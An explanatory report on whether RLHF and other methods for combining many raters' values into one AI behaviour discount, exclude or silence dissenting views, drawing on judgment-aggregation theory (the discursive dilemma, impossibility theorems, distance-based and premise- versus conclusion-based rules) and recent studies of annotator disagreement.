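# Do Systems That Combine Many People's Values Come Under Pressure to Suppress Dissent?

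## The question, and four ways a dissenting view can lose

Companies that build AI assistants shape them partly by asking people which answers are better. People disagree, but the assistant still has to behave in some way. Mathematicians were already studying how to turn many people's judgments into a single result in the eighteenth century, with elections in mind, but the problem arose in AI training only recently. The worry is that a system that must combine many people's values into one consistent whole will give dissenters less than their due.

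Suppose a user asks an assistant how many tablets of a common painkiller are dangerous. The user could be a parent whose child has got into the medicine cabinet, or someone who intends to overdose. The company shows ten people two possible replies, one that gives the number and one that withholds it and points to a helpline. Six people prefer the first and four prefer the second. The assistant can't both give the number and withhold it, so one group won't get the reply it prefers.

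Real disagreements are often milder than this. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied safety ratings of chatbot conversations in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated raters labelled unsafe but raters with a high-school education or less thought was fine.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate answers to prompts that OpenAI had chosen because the right behaviour was debatable. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by its Model Spec, which sets out how its assistants should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The 80% figure may be a little high because the model had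 learned from data about human preferences. Still, the results suggest that dissent is concentrated in a few sensitive areas.

### How ratings become behaviour

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard version, which goes like this:

1. People see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. The company collects a great many of these comparisons.
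2. The company fits a reward model, a separate program that gives any answer a single number standing for how much people like it. Fitting means adjusting the numbers until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible (usually with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model).
3. The company trains the assistant to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

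Nobody in this process has to decide what to do about the four people out of ten. Their comparisons are pooled with those of the other six, and the reply with the number in it gets a somewhat higher score. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard approach treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one underlying truth. They also note that when the penalty in the last step is weak, even a small gap in score can shift much of the assistant's behaviour towards the higher-scoring reply. A 60/40 split among raters can therefore produce a very different split in the assistant's behaviour.

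Sometimes disagreement is noise. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish raters who misunderstood the task, raters who read a vague instruction differently, and raters who hold different values. Better training helps with misunderstandings and clearer wording helps with vagueness, but neither resolves differences in values. Research on pluralistic alignment tries to train AI systems to reflect these differences instead of one averaged view. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews some of this work and cautions that a method can be designed with close attention to diversity and still collapse several acceptable answers into one target at the end.

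### Outvoted, discounted, excluded, silenced

In this report, a value source is any person, group or principle whose judgments the system should take into account. A dissenting source is one whose input conflicts with what the system settles on. It can be a majority or a minority.

**Outvoted** sources count the same as everyone else but end up on the losing side. This happens to the four cautious raters if the company gives every comparison equal weight. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the same 60/40 split, between people who like direct answers and people who like caveats, and describes the minority's view as suppressed. That word seems too strong for losing a vote. The paper makes a better point when it argues that these losses add up, so that someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that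 suits them badly on all three. This is a fair complaint about the voting rule, and it can be true even when the company has counted every vote honestly.

**Discounted** sources have less influence than their share of the population would give them. If 40% of users are cautious but only 20% of the recruited raters are, the cautious view has lost half its weight before the raters compare anything. Majorities can be discounted too. Oesterling and colleagues suggest taking a safety model built on majority votes and adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups, so that a conversation counts as harmful if any group flags it. The added rules can only move a verdict towards "unsafe", so a large majority that thought the tea was fine would lose to any group that objected. This might be sensible for a safety filter, but it gives the majority less influence than its numbers would.

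**Excluded** sources are removed before any views are combined. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about whether AI agents leak sensitive information, an AI judge read the raters' written explanations and flagged the poor ones. Staff reviewed raters with many flags, and those they confirmed as low-quality had all their annotations removed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), filtering out the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

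Their explanation is that many of the lost answers never expressed an existing opinion, because people make one up on the spot when asked about something they have no view on. If so, the filter removed noise. But they also found that the inconsistency tended in a particular direction, so removing it is not neutral, and nearly one verdict in five depends on whether their explanation is right. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists a more worrying choice for designers, which is whether to remove raters who give too many *unexpected* responses, since people who disagree give them as well as people who are careless.

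**Silenced** sources stop dissenting, or stop reporting their dissent, because of what the system does. This is the hardest of the four to document. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbot refusals, the way the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgments, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. So an assistant that always refuses might teach its users that refusing is right, and some of those users will be the next round of raters. Showing that this silences dissent would require finding people who held the opposite view and dropped it, or kept quiet about it, because of the assistant. *PrivacyAlign* guards against a small version of the problem by requiring raters to commit to their own judgment before seeing an AI-written analysis of the two responses.

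In this report, only discounting, exclusion and silencing count as suppression. Being outvoted does not, because any decision short of unanimity outvotes someone, and the answer to the question would always be yes. The literature is less strict about this distinction. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, uses "silences" to describe two raters outvoting a third. It also concedes that, with three raters per post, it can't tell a real difference in values from a misreading of the post.

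A rough test for telling outvoting from discounting is to see what happens when the two camps trade views. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, state two conditions that one might want an aggregation rule (a function from everyone's inputs to one collective output) to meet. Anonymity means that the result stays the same if people swap ballots. Pairwise neutrality means that when a group splits into two camps, the winning camp would still win if the camps traded views. If the painkiller raters traded views, six would want to withhold the number and four would want to give it. If withholding then wins, the camp of four loses either way and is simply outvoted. If giving the number wins again, the rule favours disclosure and discounts anyone who wants caution, even though it treats every rater alike. The test can't detect skewed recruitment or exclusion,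 because both happen before the rule is applied.

### What "pressure" means

Pressure is an incentive, a selection effect or a training signal that makes discounting, exclusion or silencing more likely. It can exist even if neither the system nor the people running it intend to suppress dissent. For example, a company might judge its raters by how often they agree with one another, a validation measure that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* mentions, and stop hiring those who score badly. Over a few rounds, the pool would become more uniform.

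Gabriel (2020) made an early argument of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Reinforcement learning maximises a number, so Gabriel suggested that it might be easier to align such systems with moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism, than with theories built on rights, which individuals hold against the collective and which are hard to add up. If so, the method favours some values without anyone choosing them. Gabriel did not measure this effect.

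### Two explanations

Gabriel argued more broadly that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, since even a true moral theory would not persuade everyone. Gabriel considered social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into collective decisions, but warned about its paradoxes. Four years later, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) turned this approach into a research agenda in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. They wanted developers to decide openly whom to ask, in what format, and how to combine the answers.

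One worry they raise is that feedback from diverse people might be inconsistent and make the system's behaviour inconsistent too. Another is that someone could abuse "corrections" for human bias to get rid of inconvenient feedback. The inconsistency looks a lot like a motive for that abuse.

The link between consistency and overruling people comes from judgment aggregation, the study of rules for combining several people's yes-or-no judgments on linked propositions into one collective set. In an example from Dietrich and List, three climate experts each hold consistent views. But two of the three accept that greenhouse gases will pass a certain level, two accept that passing it would leave the Arctic Ocean ice-free, and two deny that the ocean will be ice-free. The panel can't resolve this contradiction without overruling a majority on at least one proposition, and impossibility theorems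 show that the problem extends well beyond this example.

Contradictions like that are harder for a group agent to tolerate than for a crowd of pedestrians. Group agents are organised collectives, such as courts or companies, that form judgments of their own and act on them. *Collective Wisdom* contrasts them with the pedestrians, who lack the structure to form any joint judgment. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List draws a parallel between group agents and AI, as both are goal-directed, non-human agents that affect the social world.

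This suggests what might be called the coherence hypothesis, that a system that has to be coherent will drift towards discounting inputs that do not fit. When judgments conflict and one has to be dropped, the easiest to drop is the one that clashes with everything already settled. People with unusual combinations of views will make a disproportionate share of such judgments, so they will repeatedly lose influence.

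The rival hypothesis is that dissenting views lose because of the chosen rule or the data, and that coherence itself has little to do with it. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. Each rule produces a complete and consistent ranking, so the demand for coherence is the same and who loses depends entirely on the rule. Dissenting views can also lose when people rate a single answer, where there are no other judgments for the result to be consistent with. Suppose three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The average is 5, so the low rating reduces the result by a point. The median is 6, the same as if all three had rated it 6.

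The rival hypothesis is compatible with coherence forcing somebody to lose, since losing may just mean being outvoted. The hypotheses differ on whether the demand for coherence pushes people below their fair share of influence. A test would keep the raters, their ballots and the rule fixed, tighten only the demand for coherence, and measure the dissenting sources' influence relative to their numbers. If that influence falls under several different rules, the result supports the coherence hypothesis. If it changes only when someone changes the rule or the recruiting, the result supports the rival. Either way, one would need separate evidence that the dissent was real and not carelessness.

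An OpenAI dataset comes fairly close to this experiment. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 people to write and rate criteria for good answers to contested prompts. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, many of them in conflict. The core version keeps at most four, chosen to be highly rated and compatible with one another. For example, on a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes one request for relevant Islamic context and another to leave out religious commentary. The core set doesn't mention religion, which suits people who wanted no religious commentary better than those who wanted Islamic context.

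Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants, as the coherence hypothesis predicts. But when they used the full and core versions to rank new answers, the two rankings agreed on about 90% of pairs and matched the crowd's overall ranking almost equally well (0.75 for full, 0.76 for core). So the dissenters may have lost very little through coherence.

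It's hard to be confident of that. The pruning selected for both popularity and compatibility, so any loss could be due to either. The new answers were the crowd's previous favourite and two rewrites of it, which left less room for dissent to show. The results were also measured by the crowd's average ranking, so they wouldn't show that a person's view had lost out under both versions.

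## Why consistent collective judgments mean overruling someone

The raters in the painkiller example only had to pick a reply. Suppose the company also wants the assistant's behaviour to follow from reasons, and asks seven value sources to judge three propositions:

- *p*: giving the information is lawful.
- *q*: giving it harms no one.
- *r*: the assistant should give it.

All seven sources agree that *r* is true exactly when *p* and *q* are both true. Three permissive sources accept all three propositions. Two harm objectors accept only *p*, because they think the information is lawful but could hurt someone. Two legal objectors accept only *q*.

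| | *p* (lawful) | *q* (harmless) | *r* (give it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 permissive sources | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 harm objectors | yes | no | no |
| 2 legal objectors | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 5 to 2 | yes, 5 to 2 | no, 4 to 3 |

Each source is consistent, but the majority judgments contradict each other. An assistant built on those judgments would treat the information as lawful and harmless but still refuse to give it, which violates the one principle that all seven sources share.

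The company can fix the contradiction by reversing any one of the three verdicts, but each reversal overrules more than half of the group. Accepting *r* overrules four sources, and rejecting either *p* or *q* overrules five. Every source belongs to exactly two of the three majorities, so two of the three possible reversals would overrule it.

### From a courtroom to a general problem

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986. In one of their examples, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Of three judges, one accepts both points, one accepts only the contract, and one accepts only the breach. If the judges vote on each point, the court finds the defendant liable, but if they vote directly on liability, it finds the defendant not liable. Kornhauser later called this the doctrinal paradox. List's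 *The theory of judgment aggregation* (2009) mentions a similar example from 1921, and Liu and Xia's *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) traces the idea back to the mathematician Poisson in 1837.

The lawyers were asking which of the two votes a court should follow. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, argued that the problem is more general and called it the "discursive dilemma". A group can contradict itself whenever it votes on connected questions, even if nobody has labelled some of them as reasons and another as the conclusion. The votes can also happen at different times. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then find in September that its members don't want to cut other spending.

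In another of their examples, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points, so every point has a two-to-one majority, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If the group follows the majority on each point, it overrules every member on whether to give up the pay rise.

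### When majorities can contradict each other

Majorities can't contradict each other if the logical connections only link propositions in pairs. Suppose nobody can consistently accept both *a* and *b*. If one majority accepted *a* and another accepted *b*, at least one person would belong to both majorities and would be inconsistent. But three majorities don't need to share a member. In the seven-source example they can't, because a shared member would accept *p* and *q* but reject *r*, which is inconsistent.

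List states the general condition in terms of the agenda, the set of propositions (and their negations) that the group has to judge. Majority voting can produce a contradiction whenever the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, meaning that they can't all be true together, but if any one is dropped, the rest can be. Here the set is *p*, *q* and not-*r*.

Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, draws the same boundary by looking at the constraints. Majority voting always gives a consistent result exactly when the constraints can be written as a list of "either this or that" clauses with at most two parts each. "If *r* then *p*" qualifies because it means "either not-*r* or *p*". "If *p* and *q* then *r*" needs three parts, and so does the rule that preferences mustn't be circular, which is why Condorcet cycles are the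 same kind of problem. A guideline telling an assistant to do something whenever two separate conditions hold is therefore enough to make inconsistent majority judgments possible.

### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps there is a cleverer rule than majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions when the agenda includes two independent propositions and their conjunction:

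- **Universal domain.** The rule has to work for every combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments must be complete (for each proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), consistent, and closed under logic, so that the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted.
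- **Anonymity.** The result stays the same if people swap ballots.
- **Systematicity.** The verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. This combines independence with equal treatment of propositions.

A slightly different set of seven sources shows how the proof works. Let three sources accept all three propositions, one accept only *p*, one accept only *q*, and two reject all three. Then *p*, *q* and not-*r* each have four supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the rule has to treat *p*, *q* and not-*r* alike. If it accepts all of them, the group contradicts itself. If it accepts none of them, completeness requires the group to accept *r*, but *r* implies *p*, which the group has rejected.

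The argument is simpler for even-sized groups. If half the sources accept *r* and half reject it, *r* and not-*r* have equal support, so the rule has to accept both or neither.

This argument works just as well against a two-thirds rule, or even a rule that follows the minority, because it doesn't depend on a 50% threshold.

One might try giving up anonymity and keeping the rest. List reviews a series of stronger theorems that show how little this helps. If extra support never hurts a proposition, the only rule left is dictatorship, where the group always adopts the judgments of one fixed member. (Without that assumption there is also an absurd rule that always adopts the opposite of what one member thinks.)

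A set of sources is "winning" if its support is enough to carry a proposition against everyone else. Suppose Red and Blue are two winning sets, and that sources in both accept everything, those only in Red accept only *p*, and everyone outside Red accepts only *q*. All of Red accepts *p* and all of Blue accepts *q*, so both propositions pass. The group must therefore accept *r*, but only the sources in both sets accept *r*. So the overlap between two winning sets must itself be a winning set.

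Repeatedly taking overlaps leads to a smallest winning set, which is contained in all the others. It can't have more than one member, because its members could disagree about *p*, and then neither side would win and the group would have no verdict. So it has one member, who is the dictator.

Systematicity is the most contestable condition, as List and Pettit admit. A group has no obvious reason to treat "this is lawful" exactly like "the assistant should do this". If the group keeps independence but stops treating propositions alike, a few more rules become possible. Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, describes these rules for the agenda of *p*, *q* and *r*, under a mild extra condition. The group accepts a proposition only if every member of a fixed set of sources accepts it.

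If the set contains all seven sources, the rule treats them equally, but it gives supporters less weight than opponents because one opponent can defeat six supporters. It rejects *p*, *q* and *r*, as each has at least two opponents, and so it overrules five of the seven sources on *p* and five on *q*.

Nehama also studied rules that occasionally break the conditions, and found that any such rule must still be close to the ones above (or almost always reject *p* or *q*). The result only covers failure rates that shrink with the square of the group's size, so it is of little use for a group of thousands that would accept a contradiction in one case out of a thousand. It also assumes that people's judgments are independent and that every consistent combination is equally likely, which Nehama calls unrealistic.

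### Judgments with more than two values

People often give scores or estimates instead of yes-or-no answers. Dietrich and List give an example in which three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert gets the multiplication right. The median estimates of €106 thousand per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion. Averages are inconsistent too. Multiplying average productivity by the average number of workers gives €3,090 billion, but the average GDP estimate is about €3,016 billion.

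Their Theorem 1 extends the impossibility to cases like this. It says that no rule for a non-simple problem can satisfy six conditions at once. Universality, collective rationality, anonymity and independence are much as before. Pairwise neutrality is the requirement that a winning camp would still win if the two camps traded views. Reinforcement monotonicity means that if someone switches to the view the group already holds, the group's view doesn't change. (Averaging breaks this. If half the group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, and if someone then moves from 10 to 15, the average goes up.)

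A problem is non-simple if some set of values for three or more issues is inconsistent, but removing any one value makes the rest consistent. The median estimates above are an example. This definition extends the idea of a minimally inconsistent set to issues that can take many values, and it covers almost any case where one quantity depends on two others.

The theorem requires neutrality only between whole packages of judgments, so it applies even if propositions differ in kind. Every familiar rule violates at least one of the theorem's conditions. The median violates collective rationality, dictatorship violates anonymity, and rules that choose a whole consistent package at once violate independence.

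### How often it happens

An impossibility theorem only guarantees that a rule will fail for some combination of judgments, and that combination could be very rare. Liu and Xia studied how the chance of a contradiction changes as groups grow. In their model, each person has an underlying tendency plus some independent noise, and the tendencies can be correlated in any way. They proved that the chance either is zero, falls exponentially with the size of the group, falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the size, or doesn't fall towards zero at all.

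Two of their examples use the same structure as *p*, *q* and *r*. In one, each person has a 64% to 70% chance of accepting all three, and the chance of a contradiction falls exponentially as the group grows. In the other, each person may have a 4% chance of rejecting all three and a 32% chance of each of the other three combinations. Then *p* and *q* each have 64% support and *r* has 32%, so a large group will almost certainly contradict itself. If all four combinations are equally likely, a short calculation gives a contradiction about a quarter of the time in large groups.

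The seven sources resemble the bad case. If the company polled 7,000 people from a population with the same proportions, it would get the same contradiction nearly every time. Recruiting more raters helps only if the contradiction was an accident of sampling. That would be true if everyone were a competent, independent judge of a single truth, since the truth is consistent. But the methods in this section matter most when people differ in their values, and then we have no reason to expect more raters to remove the contradiction.

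Little is known about how often real groups face this paradox. In *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), List suggested that it is likely under plausible conditions, but this conclusion came from a model. Liu and Xia point out that data are scarce because courts and similar bodies make few decisions and keep many of the details private.

### Restricting the judgments that count

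Majority voting can produce consistent judgments if the members' views follow certain patterns. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, identified one such pattern, called unidimensional alignment. It holds if people can be lined up from left to right so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle is then always in the majority. The majority judgments are therefore the same as that person's judgments, so they are consistent.

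The seven sources cannot be lined up this way. Ordering them correctly for *p* and *q* requires placing the permissive sources between the two kinds of objector, but then the sources that reject *r* are at both ends.

Removing any one of the three camps gets rid of the contradiction. If the company removes the legal objectors, the remaining five sources accept *p*, *q* and *r* by majority, and the same happens if it removes the harm objectors. If it removes the permissive sources, the remaining four reject *r* unanimously, though they tie on the reasons. Whoever chooses which camp to remove therefore also chooses what the assistant does.

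The people on the losing side here are excluded. List and Pettit had in mind a gentler process, in which discussion might bring people's views closer together. Harm objectors who change their minds after hearing a good argument haven't been suppressed, but they have been silenced if they stop objecting only because the assistant keeps treating their objection as a mistake. The final ballots would look the same in both cases.

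### Allowing silence

The group could also accept fewer propositions. Under a supermajority rule, the group accepts a proposition, or its negation, only if enough people support it. According to List, the threshold that guarantees consistency is more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the group, where *k* is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. Here *k* is 3, so the threshold is more than two-thirds. Any three majorities of that size have at least one member in common, and that person can't have accepted a contradiction.

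For seven sources, this means at least five votes. Both *p* and *q* pass with exactly five, but neither *r* nor not-*r* passes. So the group holds that the information is lawful and harmless but has no view on whether to give it, although all seven agree that the answer follows from those two judgments.

A committee might be able to leave the question undecided, but an assistant has to do something when the user asks. If it refuses whenever the group has no view, three sources are enough to make it refuse, but it takes five to make it answer. That default discounts people who favour answering, while a default of answering would discount the cautious. List himself warns about stalemate, since small minorities can block any judgment.

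One might want the group at least to accept whatever follows from its other judgments. List reports that if the rule must also keep systematicity, the only rules left are oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what a fixed set of members all accept. If the oligarchs are all seven sources, the group has no view on anything, because no proposition or negation has unanimous support. If they are a smaller set, the rule ignores everyone else.

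The company could also accept the contradiction. The assistant would then describe the information as lawful and harmless but refuse to provide it. List and Pettit find this unattractive because contradictory judgments can't guide action. That seems a little strong for this case, since the assistant can still follow the verdict on *r*. But it couldn't justify the refusal to the user, and the company couldn't safely use the three verdicts to settle any further question.

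### Letting one verdict depend on another

If the group gives up independence, its verdict on *r* can depend on what people think about *p* and *q*. For example, it can treat *p* and *q* as premises and derive *r* from them. List considers giving up independence the most compelling solution, though it usually gives people an opportunity to get their way by misreporting their views.

A more general option is to go through the propositions in a fixed order and follow the majority unless earlier verdicts already determine the answer. In the order *p*, *q*, *r*, the seven sources collectively accept all three. With the same ballots but the order *r*, *p*, *q*, they reject *r*, accept *p*, and then have to reject *q*, which overrules five sources.

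Distance-based rules don't need an order. They look at every consistent package of judgments and choose the one that is closest to the sources overall. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of propositions on which two packages differ. For the seven sources there are four consistent packages:

| Package | Distance from 3 permissive | Distance from 2 harm objectors | Distance from 2 legal objectors | Total |
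|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all three | 3 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 8 |
| Accept only *p* | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 2 × 2 | 10 |
| Accept only *q* | 3 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 10 |
| Reject all three | 3 × 3 | 2 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 13 |

The rule accepts all three propositions and overrules the majority of four on *r* because that majority is the narrowest. Reversing it adds one disagreement, while reversing the majority on *p* or *q* would add three.

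The four objectors are **outvoted**, even though they are a majority on *r*. The rule counts each of their judgments as much as anyone else's, but their votes against *r* lose to the larger majorities for *p* and *q*.

The result depends on the assumption that all three propositions matter equally. Suppose the company thinks that what the assistant does matters more than why, and gives disagreements about *r* a weight of *w*. The total weighted disagreement is now 4 + 4*w* for accepting everything and 7 + 3*w* for accepting only *p*. Once *w* is greater than 3, the rule rejects *r* and must also reject either *p* or *q*, which are tied. A designer can therefore change the outcome by choosing *w*, without changing anyone's vote.

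Distance-based rules are also intractable to compute in general, whereas rules that count votes against a threshold are easy to compute, as Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) proved in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*. A distance-based result is easy to compute for four packages, but a company with hundreds of linked guidelines might have to approximate it.

### Counting sources unequally

The company could give some sources more weight than others. If each permissive source gets 1.5 votes, together they have 4.5 of the 8.5 votes, and all three propositions pass. If each harm objector gets three votes, together they have 6 of the 11 votes, and the group accepts only *p*.

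In each case the contradiction disappears because one camp has more than half of the votes, and with these three camps, no smaller share would remove it. The company also can't choose the weights once and rely on them for every future question unless it gives a single source more than half of all the votes. Otherwise the sources can always be divided into three camps that each have less than half, and the contradiction returns. Weights that guarantee consistency therefore make one source a dictator and discount everyone else entirely.

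List and Pettit describe a milder version in which someone has the authority to decide only when the votes conflict, perhaps with a right of appeal. They compare this role to that of company directors, who can resolve inconsistencies in what the shareholders want but may face a revolt if they do it badly. Most of the time, everyone still has an equal say. For an AI assistant, the obvious candidate for the role is the company that builds it, but the assistant's users can't remove anyone the way shareholders can.

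### Looking after the worst-off source

Distance-based rules don't have to minimise the total distance. Belief merging, which combines conflicting sets of beliefs into one consistent set, includes both majority and arbitration methods. Under majority methods, a view prevails if enough sources repeat it, while arbitration methods are designed to keep each source reasonably satisfied, however many others disagree with it.

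*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies two rules that take this second approach. The maximin rule minimises the distance between the result and the source furthest from it. The equity rule minimises the difference between the furthest source's distance from the result and the closest source's.

Neither rule helps much with the seven sources. Under maximin, accepting everything, accepting only *p* and accepting only *q* are tied, because each leaves at least one source two steps away. Rejecting everything is worse, at three steps. Under the equity rule, all four packages are tied, with a gap of two. Adding another thousand permissive sources would change neither result, because both rules depend only on which views are present, not on how many people hold them.

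In a simpler case, suppose that nine sources accept everything and one rejects everything. Minimising the total distance gives the nine what they want, but maximin leads to accepting only *p* or only *q*, since either is two steps from the nine and one step from the dissenter. The assistant therefore withholds the information against the wishes of the nine, for a reason that none of them gave, and so **discounts** them quite severely.

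Botan and colleagues motivate maximin with a student union buying paintings for its office, where a few members would otherwise have to work among pictures they detest. That is a good reason to protect a minority from a terrible outcome. But the Hamming distance only counts disagreements, without measuring how much each one matters to the person, so it can't be used to identify terrible outcomes.

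Another problem with the equity rule is that it can make every source worse off. Botan and colleagues construct a case with two sources and six issues in which one package is one step from one source and three steps from the other, and another package is four steps from both. The equity rule chooses the second package. They accept this consequence in their example of a teacher who buys toys that none of the children really likes in order to avoid envy.

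### Does the loser have to be a minority?

When majority judgments on different propositions contradict each other, a group that wants complete and consistent judgments has to go against the majority on at least one of them. In the seven-source example, four people agree that the assistant shouldn't answer, but because they disagree about why, the distance-based rule overrules them and satisfies the other three.

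The example lends some support to the coherence hypothesis, that a demand for coherence pushes dissenters below their fair share of influence. Voting on each proposition separately also minimises the total Hamming distance but doesn't require a consistent result, so one can tighten the demand for coherence here without changing the ballots or the rule. Without that demand, the group overrules seven individual judgments, one from each source. With it, the group overrules eight, two from every objector and none from the permissive camp.

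The distance-based rule adopts the largest camp's view in full whenever these three camps contradict each other and one is larger than the others, not only when they number 3, 2 and 2. Requiring coherence shifts a loss that everyone shared entirely onto the smaller camps. A source in a small camp on many such questions could lose far more often under a coherent system than under an incoherent one.

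The objectors lose, but the rule gives their ballots the same weight as everyone else's, and if one of their camps had been the largest, it would have won in the same way. One could reasonably object that a fair rule should spread its losses more evenly, but that objection is to this rule, which the theorems don't require anyone to use.

They don't establish pressure either, since they contain no incentives. At most, they show what a company would have to give up under each way of avoiding the contradiction. Only restricting the inputs lets it keep simple majority voting, equal votes and a complete set of consistent answers, at least for the sources who are left. A company that mainly wants the contradiction gone would therefore have a reason to look for grounds to remove a camp, and the smallest camp whose removal would resolve it is likely to be the easiest to remove.

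## Voting on reasons or voting on conclusions

A group whose majority judgments contradict each other can avoid the contradiction by voting on fewer questions. Under the premise-based procedure, it votes on the reasons and derives the conclusion from the results. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it votes on the conclusion alone and takes no collective view on the reasons.

In the seven-source example, a premise-based vote accepts *p* (giving the information is lawful) and *q* (giving it harms no one) by five to two each. Together these imply *r* (the assistant should give the information), although four of the seven sources think it shouldn't. A conclusion-based vote rejects *r* by four to three, so the assistant refuses, but the group has no agreed reason to offer a user who asks why. Two of the four objectors think giving the information is unlawful, two think it is harmful, and the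 other five sources disagree with each pair.

The two procedures can disagree in only one direction. Anyone who accepts *r* also accepts *p* and *q*, so a majority for *r* is also a majority for both reasons. Premise-based voting can therefore lead to giving the information when a majority wants to refuse, but not to refusing when a majority wants to give it. Whoever writes the rule decides which side can be overruled, because the direction depends on whether the rule sets two conditions for answering, as this one does, or two for refusing. If the rule were to refuse only when a request is both dangerous and suspicious, premise-based voting could overrule only a majority that wants to answer.

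Voting on reasons can even overrule the whole group. This happened to the employees voting on the electrocution guard, and it would happen to three sources who each doubted a different one of three conditions for answering. If ten sources each reject a different one of ten conditions, every condition passes by nine to one, but nobody accepts the conclusion. The procedure counts their ballots equally, and each source is outvoted on one condition.

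People lose out in a different way when their objection isn't on the ballot. Someone might think the information is lawful and harmless but believe a machine shouldn't discuss overdoses with anyone. In a premise-based vote, this person has to accept *p* and *q*, and so helps pass a conclusion they reject. In a conclusion-based vote, they could vote no.

Voting on reasons can also have an advantage. *Democracy and Argument*, by the philosophers Bovens and Rabinowicz, discusses a university department voting on whether to grant someone tenure, which requires being good at both teaching and research. Some members might ignore teaching or bring in private concerns, and voting on teaching and research separately might make that harder.

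### Which procedure is right more often

If the question has a correct answer, one can ask which procedure is more likely to find it. Bovens and Rabinowicz start from Condorcet's jury theorem: if voters judge independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority vote is more reliable than any one voter and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

Take three independent judges who each have a 0.7 chance of being right about each reason. The chance that at least two of them are right about a given reason is 0.784. If both reasons are true, the premise-based procedure needs a correct majority on each, which has a probability of 0.784 × 0.784, or about 0.61. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a judge votes yes only after recognising that both reasons are true, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A majority of three such judges is right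 about 0.49 of the time as well. Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas give these results for all the cases:

| Actual situation | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both reasons true | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| One true, one false | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Both false | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The conclusion-based procedure does better in the last two rows because it benefits more when judges reach the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. For example, if the information is lawful but harmful, a judge who gets both points wrong will still correctly vote to withhold it. If the four combinations of true and false reasons are equally likely, each procedure reaches the correct decision about 81% of the time.

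The two procedures differ more if the group also has to be right for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure then scores 0.61 in every row and the conclusion-based one 0.49. The premise-based procedure can't do worse on this measure, because whenever a majority is right about both reasons, a majority is also right about each one.

The premise-based procedure usually does better in larger groups. With 101 judges of the same quality, it is almost always right. But if both reasons are true, the conclusion-based procedure is right only about 42% of the time, and this falls towards zero as the group grows, because each judge is slightly more likely to vote no than yes. The problem disappears once each judge's reliability exceeds the square root of one half, about 0.71, which is just above the 0.7 in the example.

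*Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* finds that voting on premises is better in a group of any finite size, but that the gain is generally marginal when many people express independent opinions. This conclusion is milder than Bovens and Rabinowicz's, probably because the two analyses make different assumptions about how people vote. The paper treats voting as a game among people with a common interest, who can adjust their votes to make the group more accurate, whereas Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that voters simply report their own conclusions.

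A company might also care more about some errors than others. With three judges, when one reason is false, the premise-based procedure wrongly gives the information 17% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 11%. When both reasons are true, the premise-based procedure wrongly refuses 39% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 51%. A company that mainly fears helping someone to overdose could reasonably choose the conclusion-based procedure, even if the other is more accurate overall.

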